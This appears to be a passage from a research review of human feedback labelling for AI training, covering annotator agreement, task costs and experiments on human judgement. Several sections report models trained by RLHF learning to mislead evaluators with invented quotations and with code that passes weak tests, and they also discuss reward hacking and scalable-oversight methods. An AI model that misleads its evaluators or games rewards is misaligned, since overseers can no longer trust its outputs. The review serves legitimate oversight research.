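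The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, which the researchers called poor. The researchers had hoped that a large, varied dataset would give as good a return as a smaller one with more checking. They had told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. If labellers skip a check as quick as opening a link, a low price per comparison is not a good guide to the cost of a comparison that includes verification.

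Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that Meta used 27,540 demonstrations and more than a million comparisons, or at least 36 comparisons per demonstration. Meta had access to millions of example answers from outside datasets, but found that setting them aside and using a smaller, better set from its own vendors improved the model. This supports buying fewer demonstrations and spending more on each.

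### Mathematics, code and other languages

A person can choose the more pleasant of two chat replies without knowing much about the subject, but judging a mathematical solution requires following it line by line. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had labellers mark each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, where a neutral step is reasonable but makes no progress. Labellers saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. OpenAI didn't show them a worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one route.

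The first version of the task wasted a lot of time. If all the model's suggestions for a step were wrong, labellers could write their own, and the solution continued from there. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of sensible steps that made no progress, or needed constant correction. In the second version, the model wrote the whole solution in advance, and the labeller stopped at the first wrong step.

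The dataset, called PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about eleven labels per solution, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). About 95 per cent of the data came from the second version, in which the researchers also used the current grading model to pick the most convincing wrong solutions for people to check. They deliberately made the labellers' job harder because a mistake that the grading model already catches teaches it very little. As the model improves, the errors worth paying a person to find are the ones that look most like correct work.

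By 2025 some open datasets were dividing the labelling among specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as its predecessor. General requests make up 46.0 per cent. Specialists labelled the rest, nearly 22,000 comparisons, which cover code in 14 programming languages (21.9 per cent), 13 natural languages other than English (19.9 per cent), and science, technology, engineering and mathematics (12.2 per cent).

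This breadth complicates recruitment, because a vendor with 27 kinds of language work can't send every item to whoever is free, and some groups of labellers will be small. The conversations are also fairly long, averaging 3.5 turns, and the labeller has to read the earlier turns before judging the last reply.

NVIDIA's labellers appear to agree very closely, with a score of 0.890, but this is not a percentage. It is a quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two people with what chance would produce:

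κ = 1 − (average squared difference between their ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means identical ratings, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences between ratings are squared, small ones lower the score only slightly. Suppose two labellers rate pairs of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They always prefer the same answer, which is the first in half the pairs, but one labeller only gives ratings of −2 or 2 and the other only −3 or 3. Their kappa is about 0.92, even though they never give the same rating.

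### The series side by side

| Project | Labellers | Work | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors, and the researchers for the backflip | 700 to 5,500 choices per task between short clips | – |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019 | Freelancers through Scale AI | Up to 60,000 choices among four texts | 38 to 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors trained by the researchers | 64,832 comparisons of summaries | 72% |
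| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 screened contractors | 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, 33,207 with rankings | 72.6% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022 | Crowdworkers, with about 20 doing much of the work | About 162,000 comparisons of chat replies | About 63%, with researchers |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Labellers from vendors | 27,540 demonstrations, over a million comparisons | – |
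| *Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023 | Labellers able to follow mathematical solutions | 800,000 labels on single steps | – |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | Generalists and specialists | 40,476 comparisons | Kappa of 0.890 |

Time per item rose at the start of the series, from about four seconds for a clip to two minutes or more for a summary. After that, the evidence is indirect. Ranking nine answers on a twelve-part form must take longer than choosing between two summaries, but labelling a single step in a proof may take less time than either. The unit also changes from row to row, so 800,000 step labels may not represent more work than 33,207 rankings.

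The skill required of labellers rises more steadily. The 2017 work needed people who could watch a video, and the 2020 work needed careful readers. By 2023 labellers had to follow a mathematical argument, and in 2025 more than half of NVIDIA's comparisons went to specialists. Researchers chose which projects to describe, so these examples don't show how much of each kind of labelling developers were buying at the time.

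### Does agreement fall as the work gets harder?

Comparisons within a single project are better evidence than the agreement column, because the people and the method stay roughly the same. The column doesn't settle the question, since its highest figure comes from the project with the most specialists.

Stiennon and colleagues give the clearest evidence that people agree less when two answers are closer in quality, because they measured their own agreement on different kinds of pair. Even these researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, compared with about 80 per cent when one summary was written by a model and the other by a human. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from one person noticing something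 another had missed, though colleagues may also give way to each other in a discussion.

As models improve, more pairs will be difficult to judge. Anthropic's researchers expected this and found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when it rated both replies highly. Good replies may be harder to tell apart, but the researchers noted that their data also contained fewer of them, and that two replies that both score highly are bound to have similar scores.

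Agreement also depends on the question labellers are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and found agreement of 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety. When they were asked for one overall preference, agreement was 61.7 per cent. A person making the overall choice has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people do this differently. Separate questions remove that source of disagreement, but they require a second judgement per pair, and the developer still has to decide how to balance the two during training.

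Work on classification suggests that length and required knowledge do not reliably predict agreement between annotators. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), a professional annotation company supplied annotators with a bachelor's degree and at least two years' experience, who first passed a pilot. Across six tasks, the share of items given the same label by at least four annotators ranged from 44.8 to 89.9 per cent.

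The task with by far the longest items and instructions, at about 2,700 and 27,500 characters, had the lowest agreement. This is consistent with longer work producing more disagreement, but the other tasks don't follow that pattern. Labellers who sorted short items with 9,236 characters of instructions reached strong agreement 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent on a medical task with instructions half as long. The medical task didn't require medical training, which could otherwise have explained the gap, because its instructions relied on patterns in the text. None of this was fine-tuning data, and the tasks may have differed in how many labels people could choose from.

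That last difference can be enough to reverse a comparison. Two people choosing at random between two answers agree half the time, but with four answers they agree only a quarter of the time. A simple correction is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). The two projects on summaries of Reddit posts show its effect:

| Who chose | Raw agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, best of four, 2019 | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
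| Researchers, better of two, 2020 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Labellers, best of four, 2019 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Labellers, better of two, 2020 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |

The researchers seem to agree far more in 2020, but the correction removes the whole difference. Most of the labellers' improvement remains, as one would hope after the closer training. The correction doesn't adjust for differences between the summaries, which came from different models.

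Other choices raise the agreement rates without making labellers more consistent. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person had no preference. Anthropic kept only comparisons where the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip very unclear prompts and items they lacked the expertise to evaluate. The rate of 72.6 per cent therefore covers only work that these labellers felt able to do, and the hardest requests tended to drop out before agreement was measured.

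Anthropic's 63 per cent is the rate at which crowdworkers agreed with researchers, while InstructGPT's figure is the rate at which labellers agreed with one another. Shared mistakes raise agreement among labellers but not with researchers. This may be why, in 2019, labellers agreed with one another on 46 per cent of summaries and with the researchers on 38 per cent.

### What is missing from the record

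Pay is the most obvious gap. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons a person finished, and 17 of the 19 people in Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT survey thought their pay was fair, but neither paper gives the rate. Ouyang and colleagues described the cost of their method as modest compared with that of training the original model. They supported this with computing figures, which came to less than 2 per cent of the original amount, but they put no price on the labelling. A reader can't calculate the cost of a usable label from either project without guessing the wage.

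The share of work that researchers rejected is often just as hard to find. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined how papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025 describe their annotators. To test the method, two people extracted the same details from 71 papers. They matched 93 per cent of the time on the agreement score a paper reported, but only 69 per cent on how many items each annotator had labelled and 66 per cent on whether anyone had filtered the labels afterwards. After correction for chance, the last figure is 0.19, which is little better than chance. If readers can't tell whether labels were filtered, they can't tell whether a high agreement score comes from careful annotators or a strict filter.

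The most detailed accounts of how OpenAI chose and supervised its labellers date from 2020 and 2022. Stiennon and colleagues reported how many people saw each item, whom they dismissed and how they handled disagreements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* found that many developers' reports leave out these choices. The price figures for the newer RL tasks come from Barber and Denain's interviews with people in the industry.

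## Experiments on human judgement of hard answers

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how often labellers are right. Agreement rates don't measure this, because people can agree on the same mistake. With known answers, researchers can vary an answer's tone, the way a model was trained or the help labellers get, and count the wrong judgements.

### Tone and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers from Prolific look for ten kinds of fault in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered this score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a reward model trained on overall preferences gets only a weak signal about truth.

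The workers also had trouble judging each fault separately. When the researchers included a response to a different prompt, workers marked it down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although they had instructions to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. They gave these misplaced responses the lower overall score more than 97 per cent of the time, so they were evidently paying attention. Their poor first impression seems to have affected their other judgements.

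In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models answer in a cautious or an authoritative style. The researchers checked some of the responses themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'.

| Style of response | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

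The authoritative responses contained the most errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest in them, about one for every eleven that the researchers found. For normal responses, crowdworkers reported about one for every five. The direction of this difference is more reliable than its size. If the researchers divided their 300 checks evenly among the five styles they tested, each of their percentages is based on 15 errors or fewer. The researchers also knew what they were testing for.

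Low pay may explain part of the shortfall. Workers got 60 pence for each pair of responses they checked, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of fault. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, which takes longer. But the pay was the same for every style, so it doesn't explain why workers missed more errors in responses with an authoritative tone.

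### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward that imitates human judgement. They compared answers from before and after this training, without telling the evaluators which were which.

For the reading task, 35 people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a long passage, a question and two possible answers. The model had picked one answer and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which was correct. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write tests and run it. The researchers had started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped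 those who were careless, agreed blindly or appeared to use ChatGPT. A correct judgement paid $3 for reading and up to $9 for programming.

The researchers trained the reading model with one of two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the general one from users' choices between chatbot replies on a public website. In a pilot for the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

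Each result below covers 250 questions. A false approval is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted as correct. The researchers counted false approvals on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| All mistaken judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
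| False approvals | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. On the first reading test, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance, so adding more votes would have lowered accuracy further.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes before and after, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But in all three setups, more than 70 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training than before it.

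The evaluators' written reasons help to explain why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or used irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented quotations and statistics more convincing. Wrong programs written after training had fewer functions and a more tangled structure, so the students relied on their tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier program, but the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the earlier program.

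This increased the time needed to catch an error, although the questions were no harder. Based on the average times, the students needed about 13 minutes of work for each wrong program they caught before training and 18 minutes afterwards. For the reading task with the task-specific reward, the time rose from about 5 minutes to 8.6.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the time limit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which would take 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. At the same rate of pay, a full reading would cost about $16 instead of $3. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so we can't tell from the experiment how many mistakes the extra $13 would prevent. The programming result suggests that time isn't the whole explanation,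 because the students could run the code and on average stopped before their ten minutes were up.

### How training amplifies a mistake

The developer wants correct answers, raters approve answers that look correct to them, and the reward model predicts what raters will approve. Each step can add errors, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with a high predicted score.

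Random errors do limited damage. If careful raters would prefer the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time, but one label in five is accidentally reversed, 74 per cent of the labels will still favour the better answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but the better answer still scores higher.

Errors that favour one kind of answer are much worse. Suppose that raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one 60 per cent of the time. The reward model fits these labels by scoring the wrong answer higher, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, training that reaches its optimum changes the odds like this:

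odds of the wrong answer after training = odds before × exp(score gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that gave the confident wrong answer one time in ten would end up giving it more than 85 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but they show how a modest bias among raters can become a model's usual behaviour.

Two details of the experiment by Wen and colleagues support this account. The two-test reward for programming correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, while true correctness correlated at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated the evaluators well, including their habit of running only a few simple tests. The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the imitation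 rewards. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing no matter what it rewards.

The usual remedy, collecting fresh comparisons on the current model, may not help much with this problem. It works when people can see that a high-scoring answer is bad and mark it down. In this experiment, people approved more of the wrong answers among the new ones, so fresh labels would have contained the same bias.

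Giving the original raters more time may not be enough either. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, yet training on it still raised false approvals by 24 points. Those people may have made the same mistakes, or the reward model may have predicted their judgements badly. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Hosking and colleagues found possible evidence of this amplification in Llama 2 13B, a widely used model that Meta trained with human feedback. It sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

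### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

A model could point out errors that raters miss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this idea. According to Wen and colleagues, it was unusual in testing its critiques on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), reviewed code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The paper also mentions that more thorough criticism comes with more invented problems. Labellers have to spend time ruling those out.

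Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then tested which parts of a model's help are useful. Participants from Prolific judged whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate, and they could search the web to do so. An assistant built on Gemini 1.5 Pro also searched, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5 per cent of the time. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it.

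| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure in each row is calculated from the other two.) When raters could see the assistant's verdicts, they followed them whether they were right or wrong, despite several warnings that the assistant could mislead them. Without the verdicts, they got some benefit from its research and still judged for themselves. Only the version with search results and quotations was significantly better than no help (p = 0.023). This is modest evidence, because nine kinds of help were compared with the baseline.

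The researchers also offered to double some raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent right. Their accuracy without the assistant was 68.9 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for raters offered no bonus, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus seemed to help on sentences that the assistant got wrong, where unaided accuracy rose from about 61 to 67 per cent, but it did not stop raters from following the assistant's wrong verdicts.

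*Confirmation bias* (2025) also concludes that it is hard to help people judge a system that they know is usually, but not always, right. In its two studies, people judged a model's answers. In one, some participants had to consider the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. In the other, everyone could research GPT-4's claims online, and one group also got research guidance from GPT-4.

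### Hearing two sides

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent can attack it. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer and may be wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information, debate often did no better than letting the judge answer directly.

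Their own study used a much stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human judges from Prolific. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The judge then read a three-round debate, with up to 100 words per side in each round, and chose again.

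The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate (p = 0.028). With a single adviser whom they could question, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while their confidence increased. A developer that used confidence as a sign of quality would have thought the adviser was helping.

More than half of the improvement from debate only brought the judges up to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because the debate group started well below it. The percentages appear to correspond to 53 correct judges out of 92 after a debate and 39 out of 80 after the single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

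Jain and colleagues found no measurable benefit from debate. Raters who saw one argument for each verdict were right 64.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than raters with no help. This was a weaker debate, because nobody had trained the assistant to argue both sides. Raters also faced twice as much text as in the next longest version and may have ignored it. The two studies also gave people different starting points. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and fact-checkers who can search the web already have access to more information.

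There is some evidence that debate limits the damage when a model argues for the wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used language models to judge claims about Covid-19 and climate. A single adviser raised the judges' accuracy when it was right but cut it sharply when it was wrong, and debate had smaller effects in both directions. The project also included human judges, and Carro and colleagues note that the human judges in their own study gained more from debate.

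Debate doesn't remove the amplification problem. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 project in which training with debate produced less reward hacking than standard training on a model's feedback. In another project they cite, the debaters learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them. Models made the judgements used for training in both projects.

### Does help make a correct judgement cheaper?

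Help lowers the cost of a correct judgement if it raises accuracy proportionally more than it raises the time per item. None of these studies shows whether it does. For their main comparison, Jain and colleagues report only an average speed across the helped and unhelped groups, about 14 sentences an hour. In separate rounds, raters without help judged about 25 sentences an hour and raters with quotations about 15. But the raters with quotations saw only sentences on which the assistant was less confident, so the gap doesn't show how much time the quotations took.

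To reach 95 per cent accuracy by majority vote, a buyer would need 21 independent raters without quotations, each right 67.3 per cent of the time, but only 11 with quotations, each right 73.3 per cent of the time. Showing quotations would therefore save money unless it nearly doubled the time each rater spent per sentence.

That estimate is optimistic because raters tend to make the same mistakes. If five raters were each right 67.3 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 80 per cent of the time. In an earlier round with about five ratings per sentence, the majority got only 71.3 per cent of these 280 sentences right. Raters who all see the same quotations may share even more mistakes. In a follow-up, the majority of raters who saw quotations was right 84.5 per cent of the time, but many of them had already practised on the task, so the result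 can't be attributed to the quotations alone.

A judge is still a weak source of labels after a debate. If each judge were right 57.6 per cent of the time, a majority vote would need more than 100 independent judges to reach 95 per cent accuracy. Carro and colleagues assembled small groups of judges from their data. Individual judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for groups using a simple majority and 65.3 per cent for groups that gave confident judges more weight. Having groups discuss the question first made no difference.

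Filtering by confidence worked better. Judges who reported at least 85 per cent confidence after a debate were right 75.0 per cent of the time. They made up 27.6 per cent of all judges, so each judgement kept would cost 3.6 times as much as an unfiltered one. Reaching the same accuracy by voting would take nine independent judges, so the filter is cheaper. But it would probably discard judgements most often on the hardest questions, where developers most need labels. Confidence is also a poor filter if it rises when accuracy doesn't, as it did with the single adviser.

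### From paid participants to trained labellers

These experiments mostly used people who were new to the task, and practice changed the results. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's verdicts and confidence made raters significantly less accurate. If a vendor chose its labelling software after a trial with new recruits, the software could be making their work worse a few weeks later.

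Production labellers may also be trained more closely than these participants were, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers were. Hosking and colleagues think a trained, well-motivated group would avoid some of the errors they found. Wen and colleagues say their results might differ for people with more or less skill. None of the experiments had specialists judge answers in their own field, whereas GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compares experts with non-experts.

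Researchers can only score judgements on questions with known answers, but developers need human judgement most when the answer is unknown. The experiments imitate that situation by limiting participants' time or choosing unfamiliar subjects. An expert reviewing a six-hour task has more time and knowledge than these participants, but the errors may be much harder to find. The reading and programming results also come from models with about seven billion weights, which are much smaller and weaker than the models developers now train. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on such questions, but that doesn't show how many of the remaining mistakes a trained labeller would catch.

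A developer could measure this with golden questions that contain known errors, but the errors would have to come from the model being trained. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs written by a model after ordinary training. Labellers who reliably catch planted mistakes might do just as badly on mistakes the model makes itself.

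## What expert-written tasks take in hours, money and checking

Most people in those experiments were new to the work and spent minutes on each answer. AI developers also pay specialists to write tasks that take hours, but they keep that training data secret. The public has to rely instead on benchmarks, which are test sets researchers use to compare models, and on interviews with people who build and buy training tasks.

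Benchmark items and RL tasks both consist of a prompt and a grader, and the same kinds of people often write them. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees build environments for both purposes, though an employee of one start-up said that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. *First Proof* (2026) notes that the problems in FrontierMath, a research mathematics benchmark, would also suit RL because a program can check every answer.

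A benchmark may need only a few hundred items that current models mostly fail, while training needs far more tasks, at many levels of difficulty. Benchmark builders also expect other researchers to look for their mistakes. They probably spend more hours and rounds of review on each item than vendors do on the average training task. The interviews cover training tasks directly, but they record what 18 people remembered or chose to disclose, and some of those people sell training tasks.

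### Questions with one right answer

For *GPQA*, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field, who had a doctorate or were working towards one, got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would get 25 per cent.

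The specialists' errors also add to the cost of checking. They missed about a third of the questions, and their accuracy rises only to 74 per cent excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The remaining quarter includes both faulty questions and sound ones that a specialist still got wrong, and separating them takes more expert time. A vendor that kept only the questions a second specialist could answer correctly without seeing the answer would discard about a third of such a set, including many good questions, and raise its cost per usable question by half.

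*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of questions written by academics and other specialists around the world. The organisers, at the Center for AI Safety and the vendor Scale AI, first tried each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for human review. Several reviewers with graduate training gave feedback on these, and organisers and experts made the final selection. The public set has 2,500 questions, or one for every 28 attempts. This ratio overstates how much work was discarded, because some attempts may have been revisions of the same question and the organisers also kept a private set. Screening questions with models cost little, but specialists had to write each question before it could be screened.

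Other projects discard a lot too. *FrontierScience* (2026) released 160 of the more than 700 questions written for it. Short-answer questions went through at least one independent review. Open-ended research questions went through at least two, because they are graded with rubrics, which the researchers considered less precise. Experts then reviewed the whole set again.

FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, is harder still. More than 70 mathematicians worked on it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve, and that the hardest take several days. At the $110 an hour used in the earlier illustration, one blind solve lasting three working days would cost $2,640.

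Checking can cost much less if the reviewer doesn't have to solve anything. Four doctoral students in mathematics earned $26 per review for checking *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research problems intended for training. Each student chose familiar problems from a pool of about 1,000 and rated whether the statements were complete and clear, for example whether they defined their notation and made their goal plain. On each of five such points, more than 92 per cent of the reviews had full marks. These ratings show that the problems made sense to people who knew the subject, but the students did not have to establish that anyone could solve them.

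### Professional work and rubrics

Many of the tasks developers now want resemble a day's office work more than an exam question. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks covering 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The professionals averaged 14 years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

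The average task would take a professional 8.6 hours, but half take four hours or less. A few very long ones, including one of 605 hours, raise the average. Other professionals checked these estimates, which cover the time the job takes in ordinary work but not the time the author spent turning it into a test item.

GDPval also gives each task a dollar value, with a mean of $391 and a median of $147. OpenAI's researchers calculated this value by multiplying the task's hours by the median wage for the occupation, and they note that people this experienced probably cost more. They don't report how much they actually paid the experts, only that the experts were well compensated.

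Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how long a review took, but an expert grading answers to a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average. If each review took that long, five would take about nine hours, slightly more than the work itself.

Grading the finished benchmark also took a lot of expert time. Experts compared a model's work with a human's without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model on 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours per model if experts made each one separately. The experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, close to the rate for InstructGPT's contractors on ordinary requests. When other experts reviewed cases where GPT-5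 had lost to a human, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23 per cent of their ratings.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports how long the writing takes. NVIDIA recruited 38 specialists through a vendor to write 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. One task is to write a detailed investment memo on how an international vaccination fund raised money from bond investors. For each task, a specialist wrote the prompt and between 15 and 60 criteria for a good answer, then marked three models' answers against every criterion. A reviewer had to approve each stage before the specialist could start the next, and nobody was allowed to use a language model at any stage.

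Each task took its author 10 to 20 hours, or 20 to 40 minutes for each of about 31 criteria. Wang and colleagues don't give a wage, but say it was often higher than the hourly pay for full-time jobs in these professions. At $110 an hour, the author's time alone would cost $1,100 to $2,200 per task. Reviewers marked 41.4 per cent of the criteria, or about 13 per task, as needing improvement at some stage.

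To test the grading, two more specialists in the same field re-marked 1,127 pairs of answer and criterion. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.912. ProfBench's graders had much less to decide than GDPval's experts, who judged whole pieces of work. The rubric's author had already decided what a good answer contains, and the graders only checked whether each point was there. Their agreement doesn't show that another specialist would have chosen the same points, and reviewers sent back enough criteria to suggest that specialists often differ about this.

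HealthBench, whose scoring the first section describes, had many more contributors. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports 262 physicians in 60 countries for 5,000 conversations, or about 19 per physician.

| Benchmark | Authors | Items | Time per item | Human review | Agreement or accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Specialists in three sciences | 448 | Over 30 minutes for an outsider to attempt | Specialists and outsiders answer each question | Specialists 65% right, outsiders 34% |
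| Humanity's Last Exam | Academics and other specialists | 2,500 | – | Two stages | – |
| FrontierMath | Over 70 mathematicians | 338 after corrections | Hours to days to solve | – | – |
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | – | – | – |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 1,320 | Mean of 8.6 hours to do the work, median of 4 | Five reviews on average | 71% on which work is better |
| ProfBench | 38 specialists | 80 | 10 to 20 hours to write | Approval at each of three stages | Kappa of 0.912 on single criteria |

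The times in the table measure different things. GDPval reports how long it takes to do a job, ProfBench how long it takes to write a task about one, and FrontierMath how long it takes to solve a problem, though the author may have spent much longer coming up with the problem.

### What buyers pay for training tasks

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people in early 2026 and got written answers from another nine. These 18 people worked for start-ups that build RL environments, for the leading AI developers and for newer AI companies.

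| Item | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, rarely | A start-up founder |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Barber and Denain cite |
| Close copy of the workplace chat program Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Exclusive use of a task or environment | Four to five times the shared price | Two founders, independently |

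The price of a task depends on whether the buyer gets exclusive use, as well as on its difficulty. A task that sells for $450 when several developers may use it would cost about $2,000 as an exclusive purchase, so tasks of the same quality could be priced near opposite ends of the usual range. Barber and Denain do not separate exclusive from non-exclusive sales in that range.

At $110 an hour, a task price of $200 to $2,000 buys between 2 and 18 hours of a specialist's time, before paying for reviewers, rejected work and the vendor's margin. A task with as much writing as one of ProfBench's would use up most or all of the $2,000. So probably either most purchased tasks take less specialist time than ProfBench's, or the specialists earn less than $110 an hour.

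A good copy of an application can cost as much as the tasks inside it. If a developer builds 300 tasks in the $300,000 copy of Slack, the environment adds $1,000 to the cost of each task. Buyers have a reason to pay for quality. A researcher at one developer complained that many sellers use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

Reward hacking was still the interviewees' biggest worry, even though models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year. When no model could solve a task, one founder would accept it only if a second labeller had solved it blind.

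The minimum success rate is 2 or 3 per cent, but one interviewee suggested buying a mixture of tasks that the model solves 0, 5 and 30 per cent of the time. After the model has trained on the easier tasks, it begins to solve some of those it had always failed. Once it solves a task about 70 per cent of the time, the developer may drop that task and move on to harder ones.

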